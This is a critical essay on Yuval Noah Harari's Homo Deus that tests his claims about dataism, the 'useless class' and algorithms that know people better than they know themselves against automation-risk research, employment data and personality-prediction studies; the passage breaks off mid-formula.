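# Yuval Noah Harari's Homo Deus: dataism and human obsolescence

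## What the book is and the argument it makes

*Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow* is a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari about what may become of humans in the twenty-first century and after. Harari teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He wrote his Oxford doctoral thesis on the memoirs of Renaissance soldiers, and his early academic books cover medieval and early modern warfare. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species that grew out of an undergraduate lecture course and came out in English in 2014. An Israeli house published the sequel, *Homo Deus*, in Hebrew in 2015 as *The History of Tomorrow*, and the English edition is a revision, according to its copyright page (Harari 2016). Harvill Secker published the English edition in Britain in September 2016, and Harper published it in the United States in February 2017.

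The Latin title *Homo Deus* means roughly "human god". Harari argues that people will use biotechnology and computing to try to make themselves godlike, and that the same tools may make most people useless and destroy the modern faith in human feelings. The contents list on Perlego, an e-book library, shows a long opening chapter followed by three parts, in which *Homo sapiens* conquers the world, gives it meaning and loses control of it.

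### From famine, plague and war to a new agenda

In the opening chapter, *The New Human Agenda*, Harari writes that for most of history hunger, disease and violence killed millions of people, and many saw all three as part of God's plan or human nature. He argues that in the last few decades humans have turned them into "manageable challenges". By this he means that they still occur, but people know how to prevent them, usually do so, and look for someone to blame when prevention fails.

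Harari's evidence is mostly a comparison of death tolls. Between 1692 and 1694 about 2.8 million French people, 15 per cent of the population, starved to death. In 2010 famine and malnutrition killed about 1 million people worldwide, while obesity killed 3 million. Smallpox infected 15 million people in 1967 and nobody in 2014. Of the 56 million people who died in 2012, war killed 120,000 and crime killed 500,000, fewer in total than the 800,000 who killed themselves. By his figures, violence caused about 15 per cent of deaths in ancient farming societies, 5 per cent in the twentieth century and about 1 per cent in the early twenty-first.

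Harari also explains why war has declined. Nuclear weapons made a war between superpowers suicidal, and wealth shifted from things an army can seize, such as mines and oil wells, to knowledge, which it cannot. Rwanda could profit in 1998 by looting coltan, an ore used in phones and laptops, from neighbouring Congo, but China would gain nothing by invading Silicon Valley, whose wealth is in knowledge rather than mines. Harari calls the result the New Peace. Peace used to mean that no war happened to be going on, but in most countries it now means that nobody can imagine one breaking out. He adds that nothing guarantees this peace will last, and that cyber warfare, for example, might end it.

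Harari asks what people will do with their time, money and new powers if famine, plague and war are in decline. He thinks success makes people more ambitious, and that their next aims are likely to be immortality, happiness and divinity.

Harari bases the case for immortality on values that most people already hold. Modern doctors treat death as a set of technical problems that might each be fixed, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights sets no age limit on the right to life, so medical research has no natural stopping point. Harari cites Calico, a company that Google launched with the stated mission "to solve death". He does not expect it to succeed soon, and he considers hopes of eternal youth within this century premature. Life expectancy doubled in the last century because fewer people died young, and in his view medicine has not yet extended the natural human lifespan by a single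 year.

Japanese real incomes rose fivefold between 1958 and 1987, yet people in Japan were no more satisfied in the 1990s than in the 1950s. Harari attributes this to expectations rising with living standards, and argues that contentment ultimately depends on the body's chemistry. He concludes that people who want lasting bliss will be tempted to alter that chemistry.

The last aim, divinity, means the power to redesign living things, including humans. In a talk that Joanne Myers hosted at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York (published as Harari and Myers's *Homo Deus*, 2017), Harari described this as human design replacing natural selection after 4 billion years, possibly producing the first lifeforms not made of organic matter. In the book, he then undercuts his hopeful opening by reasoning that computers powerful enough to understand and defeat ageing would probably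 be powerful enough to replace humans at any task (p. 66, quoted in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*).

### Humanism, and the baboon as a calculator

Harari's idea of humanism explains why that would be more than an economic problem. He uses the word more widely than most people do, to mean the modern belief that human feelings and choices are the highest source of authority and meaning. In the transcript by Harari and Myers, he contrasts this with the European Middle Ages, when people turned to God, through scripture or a priest, to learn who should rule or what was right. Humanists turn to people instead, so voters decide who governs and customers decide whether a car is good. Humanists also see nothing wrong with two men being in love if they harm nobody, whatever the Bible says. A humanist teacher hopes above all that pupils will learn to think for themselves.

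Harari calls this a religion, which annoys some readers, but he defines religion broadly. According to Sivers's reading notes on *Homo Deus*, he counts as a religion any all-encompassing story that gives human laws and values superhuman legitimacy, whether or not it involves a god. He describes liberalism as the kind of humanism that places authority in each individual's free choice.

Harari defines an algorithm as a methodical set of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions, and he applies the word to computers, animals and people alike. His best-known illustration, which Sivers copied out, is a baboon that sees both bananas and a lion. The baboon has to weigh its chance of getting the bananas against the risk of being eaten. It calculates with its whole body, through hunger, a watering mouth and trembling at the sight of the lion, and the answer is a feeling.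 If the baboon is going to risk it, its hair stands up, its muscles tense, it takes a deep breath and it charges. Harari holds that humans make 99 per cent of their decisions this way, through sensations, emotions and desires that natural selection has refined over millions of years.

If that is right, the feelings that humanists treat as the final authority are produced by a mechanism. Harari then attacks the idea that someone directs the mechanism and makes the choices. In a passage that a review in Inference quotes, he describes a person as many algorithms "lacking a single inner voice or a single self". He cites a woman named Sally, who wore electrodes on her head in an experiment and found that the voices of self-doubt fell silent. Afterwards she wondered who she was without them and where they had come from. In pages excerpted by the blog Startup-Book, Harari concludes that the sense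 of being one continuous person comes from a "narrating self" that discards most experiences and makes a story from the few it keeps. He puts the self in the same class as nations, gods and money.

Harari presents "organisms are algorithms" as a conclusion of the life sciences. The historian Ian Hesketh objects in *A Big History of the Future* that, as far as he can tell, only Harari has ever made that claim. Hesketh thinks Harari took the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of evolution as an algorithmic process and stretched it to cover the organisms it produces, without citing Dennett or anyone else. Harari stretches the term in a similar way in one of his examples, where a vending machine that makes tea by fixed steps runs an algorithm, and the man who presses the button and drinks the tea is himself an algorithm.

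Hesketh's complaint has force, though it is partly about attribution. The deeper problem is how broadly Harari defines an algorithm. If any orderly series of steps counts, it is unsurprising that a baboon qualifies, but it does not follow that a computer could carry out the same steps, or that nothing would be lost if it did. Harari knows this question is open and returns to it on the last page.

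Harari also distinguishes intelligence from consciousness. Intelligence is the ability to solve problems and perform tasks, with or without feeling anything. Consciousness is the capacity for subjective experiences such as pain, pleasure, love and fear. The baboon uses both, since it solves its problem by feeling hungry and afraid. A chess program solves its problem and, so far as anyone knows, feels nothing. Harari thinks humans are in danger of losing their value because intelligence is separating from consciousness. He writes, "Intelligence is mandatory, but consciousness is optional" (p. 312, quoted in Startup-Book).

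### Three threats to liberalism

Harari concedes that people have kept voting and shopping even though philosophers have long doubted free will. He writes that the danger to liberalism now comes from useful devices and institutions that make no allowance for individual free will. On page 307 he lists three developments that could make the liberal belief obsolete.

- Humans lose their economic and military usefulness, so the economic and political system stops attaching much value to them.
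- The system still needs humans as a collective but no longer values them as unique individuals.
- It goes on valuing some unique individuals, but these are an elite of upgraded superhumans and the mass of people are left out.

Harari bases his argument about the loss of usefulness on history. In his talk with Myers, he said that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools, hospitals and sewers for the masses because they needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. Modern armies already rely on small numbers of specialists, together with drones and cyber weapons. If civilian employers also come to rely on a few specialists and machines, governments lose their reason to invest in ordinary people, who become what he calls a "useless class".

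Harari argues that people could keep their jobs and still lose their standing as individuals if software made better choices than they did, because there would be less and less reason to ask each person what he or she wanted. He calls the creed that would justify this arrangement "dataism." He also points out that kings in the past only imagined they were abler than peasants, whereas bioengineering could make an upgraded elite abler than everyone else. He thinks this biological gap, once open, would be almost impossible to close.

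These developments do not depend on one another, so refuting one does not refute the rest. People might hand over their decisions to machines even if mass unemployment never comes, and full employment would not stop the rich from buying better bodies.

Harari ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms and life just data processing, whether intelligence or consciousness is worth more, and what will happen to society, politics and daily life once algorithms that feel nothing know people better than people know themselves. He is less confident about the first question here than in earlier chapters, where his answer had seemed to be yes.

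### Possibilities and prophecies

Harari qualifies his forecast that humankind will pursue immortality, bliss and divinity in a passage that the Finnish innovation fund Sitra published as an extract, *We had better understand what is happening*. The forecast concerns humankind as a collective, and most individuals will play little or no part. He is not endorsing these aims, which he says may be a big mistake. He predicts only that people will attempt them, and they may fail, as the Soviet communists failed to abolish inequality even though their attempt shaped a century of Russian history. Most important to him, the forecast is "less of a prophecy" than a way of discussing the choices people face now, and he would be glad if readers chose differently and proved him wrong.

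The last warning rests on what Harari calls the paradox of historical knowledge, which is that knowledge is useless unless it changes behaviour, but soon goes out of date if it does. People, unlike the weather, react to predictions about them. If economists discovered the basic laws of the economy, banks, governments and customers would use them to gain an advantage. Their behaviour would change, and the laws would no longer describe it.

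Harari's example is Karl Marx, who expected revolution to begin in leading industrial countries such as Britain, France and the United States. "Marx forgot that capitalists know how to read," Harari writes. In Harari's account, they studied Marx's diagnosis, improved workers' conditions and drew workers into the political system, so the revolution never came. The story is a good one but hard to check. Wages might have risen and voting rights expanded even if nobody in power had read *Das Kapital*, in which case Marx was simply wrong and no paradox is needed to explain why the revolution didn't happen.

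The same doubt applies to *Homo Deus*, since if the future Harari describes does not arrive, that may be because people heeded him. An early review in Publishers Weekly pointed out that he claims to offer "possibilities rather than prophecies" but builds a strong case for one very specific outcome. In the talk with Myers, he told the audience that he had given them no forecasts, only possibilities that they could still do something about. But a few minutes later, asked about Israel, he said that big trends are easier to predict than small events, and that a fundamental change in the job market through artificial intelligence was "a prediction I'm willing to stand behind". It seems fair to hold him to that prediction and to treat the rest as scenarios with some support.

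### The opening premise after 2020

The claim about famine, plague and war is different because it described the present, so events could test it quickly. Covid-19 killed millions of people from 2020 on. In *Homo Deus author Yuval Harari shares pandemic lessons from past*, a South China Morning Post interview conducted during the pandemic, Linda Lew asked Harari whether he still believed that mankind had largely reined in plagues. He answered that humans have the power to do so but not always the wisdom to use it. He said medieval people never learned what caused the Black Death, while scientists needed only two weeks to identify the coronavirus, sequence its genome and develop a test. He also quoted his book, where he had written that a new Ebola outbreak or an unknown flu might still kill millions, and that people would then see "an inexcusable human failure" where their ancestors saw fate.

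That is a fair defence of the cautious version of the claim. It works less well for a bolder sentence soon after it in *The New Human Agenda*, where Harari wrote that major epidemics would probably continue to endanger humankind only if humans created them "in the service of some ruthless ideology". The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, but neither main explanation, a jump from animals or a laboratory accident, fits that description.

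Harari changed his tone on war before Russia invaded Ukraine. On 9 February 2022, fifteen days before the invasion and with Russian troops massed on the border, he published *Yuval Noah Harari argues that what's at stake in Ukraine…* in The Economist. He wrote that war had declined because humans made better choices, so the decline could be reversed if even one side chose badly. In GZERO Media's *Why the world isn't fair*, a later conversation with Ian Bremmer that also covered the war in Gaza, he suggested that a third world war may already have begun on the day of the invasion without anyone knowing it.

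Harari had allowed that war might return, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine does count against his explanation of the peace. He had expected conquest to survive mainly in regions with old-fashioned economies, such as the Middle East and Central Africa. A large war between two European states does not fit that expectation. One could answer that Russia depends heavily on oil and gas and so belongs among the old economies, but then the theory covers much less of the world than the chapter implies.

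The rest of the book survives this better than one might expect, because Harari never made the pursuit of godlike powers depend on universal peace and plenty. In the extract on Sitra's site, he says that billions of people will go on facing poverty, illness and violence while elites reach for eternal youth, because people in palaces have always had a different agenda from people in shacks. But war makes that pursuit harder to steer. By 2022 Harari was warning that a return to the law of the jungle would move money from teachers and nurses to tanks and missiles, and would wreck the cooperation that countries need to regulate artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

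## Intelligence without consciousness and the "useless class"

Harari said the one prediction he would stand behind is a fundamental change in the job market. The book's case for it begins with what machines could do in principle. People have long feared that machines would cause mass unemployment, but so far new trades have replaced the old ones because there was always something humans did better. In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, Harari (2017) argues that no law of nature guarantees this will continue.

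1. Every animal, humans included, is a collection of organic algorithms that natural selection has shaped.
2. A calculation comes out the same whatever the calculator's material. Two beads and two beads make four on a wooden abacus or a plastic one.
3. So nobody has grounds for saying that machines will never equal or beat organic algorithms at some task.

The third step is weaker than it looks because it claims only that machines will eventually match people, without specifying when or at what price. A robot that could do a plumber's work in the year 2300, or today for a million dollars a day, would satisfy it without putting any plumbers out of work. Harari partly admits this when he explains why archaeologists are safe. Their work needs sophisticated pattern recognition, but it makes so little money that he doubts any company or government would pay to automate it.

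Harari has other reasons for expecting the change soon. He writes that experts who said "for ever" often turned out to mean a decade or two. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job that could not be automated in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were working on self-driving vehicles. He also points out that people have made themselves easier to replace by specialising. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to shape spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does much narrower work, and Harari reckons that most modern jobs make no use of 99 per cent of human abilities. The argument from specialisation is his best, because it holds even if organisms are not algorithms.

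In his talk with Myers, Harari applied the example of modern armies to medicine. Hospitals might keep a few elite researchers, as armies keep special forces, and leave diagnosis and most treatment to machines. In *Yuval Harari*, a podcast interview with Klein, he added that when machines first competed with human muscle, people moved to work that needed thinking. Now machines compete at thinking too, and Harari knows of no third kind of ability to which everyone could move. New jobs will appear, he said, but they will help only if humans do them better than algorithms. Even then, a 50-year-old cashier may not manage to become a software engineer, whereas farmhands who went to work in car factories moved from one low-skilled job to another.

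### Useless to whom

Harari means that the "useless class" would be useless to the economy, the army and the state. He told Klein that they would still matter to their mothers and children. Smith's *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* reports a September 2016 talk in London, where Harari said that the useless class and the upgraded elite might eventually become separate species. He called this "a distant possibility", which is more cautious than much of the book. In the extract, he adds that the owners need not be human. The law already lets companies own property and sue, so it might one day let an algorithm own a transport empire.

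Harari expects people who lose their economic power to lose their political power too, but this doesn't follow automatically. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments spend heavily on them. The Gulf monarchies fit his fear better, since oil pays for their citizens' comfort and those citizens have little political say. Harari worries more about poor countries than rich ones. He told Myers's audience that Sweden could tax its big companies and pay everyone an income, but he couldn't imagine the United States taxing Google to support unemployed textile workers in Bangladesh.

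### What consciousness might be worth

Harari holds that intelligence is decoupling from consciousness, but this is hard to reconcile with the first two steps of his own argument. If organisms are algorithms and some organisms are conscious, then some algorithms are conscious. If the material makes no difference, the same algorithm in silicon ought to be conscious too. McCay (2018) makes this point in a footnote in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, noting that Harari gives no reason to reject functionalism, the view that a system's organisation, rather than its biology, makes it conscious.

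Harari could answer that computers reach the same results through different algorithms that involve no feeling, and he suggests something like this to Klein. That is possible, but his premises allow conscious machines just as easily. In Overcoming Bias' *On Homo Deus*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of brain emulations, software that copies the workings of a particular human brain. An emulation would run the human algorithm itself, so Harari would find it hard to deny that it had feelings. Machine consciousness would not protect anyone's job, because a conscious machine could replace a driver as well as an unconscious one could. It matters more to Harari's other worry, that intelligence might take over a world in which nobody is left to experience anything.

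McCay, a legal scholar in Sydney, argues that consciousness may be worth money. He draws on David Hodgson, an Australian appeal judge and philosophical writer who distinguished reasoning by rules, where the premises settle the conclusion, from "plausible reasoning", where they don't. For example, a judge whose witnesses contradict each other and the documents must decide whom to believe, with no formula for weighing an honest manner against a written record. Hodgson thought people do this by taking in the whole situation at once, in conscious experience. Because each such experience is unique and general laws apply only to classes of things, he concluded that no law could dictate the response. If he was right, unconscious machines lack a skill that judges, scientists, architects and social workers are paid to use.

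McCay assumes Hodgson's theory without defending it, and he concedes that his reassurance fails if machines become conscious. The argument from uniqueness looks doubtful, since every email is unique too, and a spam filter still sorts emails fairly well by applying general rules to features they share. Employers also pay for good decisions, however the decider reaches them. In McCay's more modest version, weighing unlike things is merely very hard to automate, and the worst effects on employment come later than Harari fears. That version needs no special theory of consciousness and can be tested against evidence about machines at work.

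### The economists' reply

Harari assumes that people need something they do better than machines. According to the economic theory of comparative advantage, however, people can earn a living from work that machines do better, as long as machine time is scarce.

Suppose a computer can produce 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans in an hour, and a person can produce 1 contract or 2 lesson plans. The computer is better at both, but in the time it takes to write one lesson plan it could write 5 contracts, while a person could write only half a contract in the time they need for a plan. Now suppose there are 10 computer hours and 100 human hours, and schools need 200 lesson plans. If the computers write the plans, they have no time left, and the people produce 100 contracts. If the people write the plans, the computers produce 1,000 contracts, so everyone can be better off if the people keep working.

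In the same example, the reply fails if computer time becomes cheap enough. A computer would need a tenth of an hour to write the two lesson plans that take the person an hour, so no employer will pay the person an hourly wage above a tenth of the computer's hourly price. If computer time costs $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $20. If it falls to $10, the most anyone will pay is $1. Comparative advantage still holds at that wage, but a person who needs $3 an hour for food and rent can't live on it. Cheaper goods would help, though machines would also compete with people for land and electricity.

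*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) uses a model that makes the disagreement over human obsolescence more exact. The economy's output is Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β, where L_S is human work on tasks that computers can also do, C is computer capital, and L_NS is human work on tasks that computers can't do. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much L_NS matters. As computing gets cheaper, C grows and makes each hour of L_NS more valuable, so people move into that work. Harari in effect expects β to fall to zero. Output is then L_S + C, so an hour of human work is worth only as much as the computing that could replace it, and the price of computing keeps falling.

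Klein's point that people like dealing with people is a reason to think β will stay above zero. He could learn yoga from a computer but doesn't, and students could read the books but want teachers. Harari replied that computers will soon read emotions better than any doctor, but this doesn't quite answer Klein, because a customer who wants a human being in the room still won't have one. It is much less clear how many customers will pay extra for a human, and whether that could support billions of workers.

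### Where the 47 per cent came from

Harari cites figures from Frey and Osborne, who put 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of computerisation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they took 70 occupations they felt confident about and labelled each one 1 if computers could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described each occupation with nine scores from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database, including finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They chose these scores because they thought handling objects in cluttered places, creative work and dealing with people would take longest to automate. A statistical model trained on the 70 labelled occupations used the scores to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations. Those above 0.7 counted as high risk.

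The researchers tested the program by training it on half the labels and having it predict the rest, repeating this with a hundred random splits. It scored about 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That is a good result, but it shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' judgements, including any mistakes they made about which tasks are hard for computers.

Harari turned these scores into dated forecasts, writing that there is a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033. Frey and Osborne wrote of "perhaps a decade or two" and did not estimate how many jobs would be lost. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) said that their study "wasn't even a prediction". Harari also gives chefs a 96 per cent chance of replacement, but the original list gives chefs and head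 cooks 10 per cent. He may have used the figure for another kind of cook.

The best-known challenge is *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), who objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Using a survey of what individual workers did, they estimated that 9 per cent of US jobs were automatable. Many people in supposedly high-risk occupations spent time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with others face to face. They added that the 9 per cent was not a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks and new technology creates demand for other work.

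Osborne and Frey replied that the lower estimate used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so a woman with a doctorate who drove a taxi would seem less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This criticism is fair. They also argued that firms simplify work to suit machines, as farms did for the tractor. Their example of waiters held up less well. Their experts had called waiting tables non-automatable, but the program classified it as automatable. They took the opening of Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, as proof that the program was right, but Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019.

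With seven years to go until 2033, the ranking of occupations has held up better than Harari's deadline. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the scores with US employment from 2019 to 2024. In slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where she works, Broady reports that employment fell by an average of 2.6 per cent in high-risk occupations and 6.3 per cent in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 1.9 per cent in low-risk ones, though individual occupations within these groups varied widely.

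| Occupation | Risk score | Change in US employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −50.7% |
| Models | 98% | +130.6% |
| Switchboard operators | 96% | −47.5% |
| Industrial truck and tractor operators | 93% | +28.0% |
| Personal financial advisors | 58% | +28.7% |
| Web developers and digital interface designers | 4.2% | +28.3% |
| Database administrators and architects | 3% | −41.7% |

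Those averages may not be reliable, because they cover only 73 occupations and a single unusual case can shift them. One low-risk entry shows a 78.7 per cent fall, but it pairs surgical assistants with physician assistants, so the fall may come from mismatched job titles. If each occupation counts equally, removing that entry raises the low-risk average to about 6.4 per cent. Removing models from the high-risk group lowers its average to about minus 6.4 per cent. Wages rose by between 21 and 26 per cent in all three groups, but these figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, and US prices rose by more than a fifth over the same years.

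The OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found a similar pattern across 21 countries. Employment grew in every country over a decade, with increases of 6 per cent in high-risk jobs and 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Automation may have changed which jobs people held, but it had not produced an unemployable class.

### Harari's examples now

Driving has changed more slowly than Harari expected. In 2017 he told Myers's audience that the only debate was whether self-driving vehicles would take five, ten or fifteen years to spread and push drivers out of work. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, now sells rides in several American cities in cars with nobody at the wheel, but most taxis, trucks and buses still have drivers. Automation has not put forklift drivers out of work either, although Frey and Osborne considered forklifts "imminently automatable" in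 2013. The table counts forklift drivers among industrial truck operators, whose number grew by more than a quarter.

Harari was more perceptive about programming. When others recommended it as a refuge, he said nobody could guarantee that humans would keep doing it better than computers. Frey and Osborne gave applications developers only a 4.2 per cent risk of automation. Broady and colleagues report that by 2026 Spotify had announced that most of its developers no longer needed to write code and could review what AI had written. They also cite an estimate by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that AI could automate nearly 75 per cent of programming tasks. Developers who review code still have jobs, although a company may need fewer of them.

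Harari was also right to doubt that art was safe from automation. Frey and Osborne thought creative work was safe mainly because nobody could state human tastes clearly enough to program them, but generative AI avoids this problem by learning from examples. Broady and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, as funny as or funnier than jokes by humans. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarises a 2023 reappraisal in which Frey and Osborne still thought creative jobs less prone to automation, but warned of more competition and lower wages. A count of jobs would not show the lost income of an illustrator who keeps working but earns much less.

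In medicine, the best evidence is a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI support, though that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists still read the scans, but earlier results from the trial had shown a 44 per cent cut in their reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer (January 2026).

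Harari would call this a passing stage. Collins (2018), in *A New Useless Class?*, quotes a later article in which Harari recalls that teams of humans and computers beat computers at chess for some years after 1997, until the computers became so good that the humans added nothing. Collins adds that a person who can overrule an algorithm more often worsens its results than improves them. The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without AI but had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it can't show whether this is true of mammography.

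### Doing the work and losing the job

One test is more directly relevant to Harari's claim that a machine needs only the abilities a particular job demands. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. That result is more than a year old and companies have released stronger models since, so it only shows what agents could do in late 2025.

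Even a perfect score would leave part of many jobs untested, because freelance projects usually come with a brief someone else has written. Employees often have to work out what is worth doing, which takes some of the judgement McCay had in mind.

Broady's employment figures stop in 2024, so they don't cover the effects of models released since then. For more recent evidence, Broady and colleagues cite a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas of 300,749 job cuts, from all causes, that US employers announced in the first four months of 2026. Such counts leave out hiring, so they don't measure unemployment. The consultancy also suggested that technology companies were moving money from jobs to AI even where AI was not replacing the workers, which would mean that people can lose their jobs because of AI even when it can't do their work.

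## Algorithms that know us better than we do, and data as a religion

Harari also worries that, even with full employment, people will stop consulting their own feelings and let software decide for them. In the transcript by Harari and Myers, he says that humanists moved authority from God to human feelings, and that it is now "shifting back to the clouds", meaning the clouds of Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

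Harari's example is choosing a book. A medieval reader asked a priest, who recommended the Bible. A humanist browses a bookshop and follows her gut instinct. An Amazon customer gets a suggestion based on what she and millions of similar customers have liked, and if she reads on a Kindle, Amazon also learns which pages she reads slowly and where she gives up. Harari expected the device to acquire face recognition, so that it could detect when she laughed or was bored. He thought that sensors on or inside her body would record how each sentence affected her blood pressure, probably within five to ten years of 2017. By the end of *War and Peace* she would have forgotten most of the novel, while Amazon would know her personality type and "how to press your emotional buttons". Many people now wear watches that track their heart rate, but Kindles still record page turns, not heart rate.

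Amazon could then advise her on what to study, whom to date and how to vote. Harari argues that this advice only has to be better than the average person's own decisions, and people often decide after ten years that they chose the wrong career or spouse. He thinks trust will grow from experience, as it did with Google Maps. A driver ignores the app, trusts her instinct and gets stuck in traffic. Next time she follows its directions, and eventually she can't find her way without it.

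### Prediction, diagnosis and advice

These examples require three different abilities: predicting what someone will do, detecting a fact about their body, and judging what would be good for them. Harari treats success at one as progress towards the others.

Google Maps works because the driver picks the destination, wants to get there soon and finds out within the hour whether the advice was good. A couple can't check advice about marriage this way, because they can't compare their ten years together with the ten years each would have spent with somebody else. Harari's proposed measure, regret, is also a human feeling. If an algorithm has authority because it leaves people with fewer regrets, then their feelings still determine what counts as a good choice, and the algorithm's role is to help them make one.

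In *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) recalls that the actress Angelina Jolie took a genetic test in 2013 and learned that she carried a dangerous mutation of the BRCA1 gene. According to the databases he cites, women with the mutation had an 87 per cent probability of breast cancer. Jolie felt well and had no cancer, but she chose a double mastectomy. The test revealed a fact about her body that she could not have learned by introspection. Harari then imagines the algorithms urging her, "Do something about it — now!", but no such instruction follows from a probability. Another woman with the same result might prefer frequent scans to surgery without making a mistake, because the choice depends on how she weighs an operation against years of worry.

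Harari extends the medical model to emotions in a later interview, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*. He says that a machine could diagnose anger as doctors diagnose flu, and rate someone's anger at 6.8 out of ten while the person denied being angry. People do misjudge their own moods, so this is his most plausible case of a machine knowing someone better than they know themselves. But a flu test detects a particular virus, whereas a racing heart can come from anger, fear, excitement or exertion. In his talk with Myers, Harari imagined North Koreans wearing biometric bracelets that would reveal their anger at a picture of Kim Il-sung. A bracelet that mistook fear for anger might suit the regime just as well, so the technology could be dangerous even if it were inaccurate.

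More data would not settle some choices, even in principle. *Week Three*, Chace's review of the book's last part, quotes a passage in which Harari resolves at New Year to diet and go to the gym. A week later he would rather ask Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, to turn on the television and order pizza. Even a perfect forecast that he will enjoy the pizza tonight and regret it tomorrow would not settle what Cortana should do, because someone still has to decide whether tonight or tomorrow matters more.

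### What the Facebook study measured

The book's best-known evidence about prediction is a study of Facebook Likes by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). The study used 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer model predicted their scores from the articles, films, musicians and other things they had Liked, and their Facebook friends filled in a separate questionnaire about them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgments.

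Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015) gives how many Likes the model needed to outperform each kind of human judge. The human scores come from an earlier survey of research by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones, according to 24flix's *Computers Judge Personality Better Than People Do* (2015).

| Human judge | Correlation with self-ratings | Likes the model needed to do better |
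|---|---:|---:|
| Work colleague | 0.27 | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 0.45 | 70 |
| Family member | 0.50 | 150 |
| Spouse | 0.58 | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, so the typical spouse was still slightly more accurate than the algorithm. The friends in the study were also at a disadvantage, because they answered only 10 questions about each volunteer.

Sherman (2018), in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, converts the correlations into success rates. If people rate themselves above average on a trait, their friends will correctly predict this 74.5 per cent of the time and the model 78 per cent. Both figures are too high, because the conversion adds half the correlation to 50 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve, the figures are nearer 66 and 69 per cent. Sherman, who reviewed the paper before publication, adds that the friends' and the model's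 judgements captured largely different things about the volunteers. Each still predicted the self-ratings after the researchers had allowed for the other, which is a reason to consult both.

These correlations could not show that a machine knows people better than they know themselves, because the researchers scored every judge by agreement with the volunteers' own answers. A model with a perfect score would only have reproduced those answers, including any mistakes. Sherman also points out that people choose what to Like, so the model was in effect linking one kind of self-description to another.

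In a more telling test, the researchers compared the predictions with outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model predicted some of these better than the volunteers' own personality scores did, so Likes contain information that a personality questionnaire doesn't capture. But it is easier to outpredict a questionnaire than the person who filled it in, because someone who takes drugs knows that they do, whatever they wrote about their conscientiousness.

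In the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, Youyou suggests that people may "augment their own intuitions and judgments" with this kind of analysis when they make important decisions. Harari's argument requires them to go further and defer to it.

### Predicting a life

Advice about careers and marriages also requires some idea of how a life will go, which is much harder to predict than answers to a questionnaire. Even forecasts about whole populations can go wrong. Harari's book cites Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate flu outbreaks before health officials had their figures. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimates for the United States were roughly twice too high, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Some of the searches it used had matched earlier flu seasons only because they also rose in winter, and healthy people look up flu when it is in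 the news.

The most thorough test of predictions about individuals is a contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020). The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of American families, using data from the Fragile Families study, which has followed thousands of families with children born around 2000. One task was to predict school grades at age 15 from 12,942 pieces of information gathered between birth and age nine. The teams could train their programs on 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entry scored 0.19. Across the six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

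Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below what the best program had predicted. Their analysis divides the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]

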